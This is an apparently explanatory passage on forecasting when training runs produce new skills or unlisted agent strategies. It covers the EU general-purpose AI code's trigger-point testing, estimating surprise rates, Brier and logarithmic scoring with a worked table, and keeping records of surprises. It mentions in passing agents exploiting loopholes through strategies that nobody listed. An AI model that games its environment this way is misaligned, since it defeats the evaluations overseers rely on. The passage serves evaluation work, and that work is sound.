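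The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter that applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle. *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, describes lighter tests at trigger points and a review of the provider's safety framework at least every 12 months. Lighter tests save money, but they work as a screen only if ability shows up on them first. How gradually ability must rise for the code to work depends on where a provider puts its trigger points. One framework text on METR's website, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), combines such trigger points with safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. Open-ended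 testing addresses strategies nobody has listed more directly than the other measures do.

### Writing the forecast down and scoring it

A forecast should assign a separate probability to strategies it doesn't list. A developer's earlier runs are the best starting point for estimating it. If 3 of 20 comparable runs produced an unlisted strategy, a standard estimate adds one to the number of surprises and two to the number of runs, which gives 4/22, or 18 percent. The same rule gives 1/5, or 20 percent, after three runs with no surprises, so a short clean record shouldn't make a forecaster confident. A new simulator, a much larger budget or a long list of suspected loopholes should raise the estimate.

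As with a named skill, the forecaster has to define in advance what counts as an unnamed strategy. For instance, the definition might require that two reviewers who know the list agree the strategy isn't on it, and that it occurs in at least 5 percent of test games.

A good scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated probability, does this. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of something unlisted is 20 percent. Stating 20 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Stating zero gives 0.20, and stating 50 percent gives 0.25. Statisticians call the rule proper because a forecaster's honest belief always gives the lowest expected penalty.

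For the date of an onset, the forecaster can apply the same score at several points in training. Take the earlier forecast for the mouse and a rival forecast that expects the skill sooner, and suppose the onset comes at 500,000 episodes:

| Onset by | Mouse forecast | Rival forecast | Happened? | Penalty for mouse forecast | Penalty for rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 episodes | 10% | 50% | No | 0.010 | 0.250 |
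| 400,000 episodes | 50% | 80% | No | 0.250 | 0.640 |
| 2 million episodes | 85% | 95% | Yes | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Average | | | | 0.094 | 0.298 |

A run that never shows the skill within the budget counts as "No" on every line, so scoring it needs no special rule.

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence too lightly when events are very unlikely. If something unlisted happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 percent gets a penalty of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1 percent gets 0.998, although the second considered it a tenth as likely. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives penalties of 4.6 and 6.9. It is also proper, and its penalty is infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to what happened.

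Finally, forecasters should keep a record of every run, including the uneventful ones. Leaving those out would make surprises look more common than they are, and the next forecast would start from too high a rate. For each surprise, the record should include what the agent did, the probability given to "something unlisted", the date somebody noticed, and the date of the earliest saved game in which it occurs. The time between the two dates shows how long the tests missed it. Forecasters should also add the simplest test that would have caught the surprise, and run it on every later project. Even a complete record takes time to become informative. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of a surprise in each of 20 runs, about four surprises would be expected, but anything from one to seven would be unremarkable.
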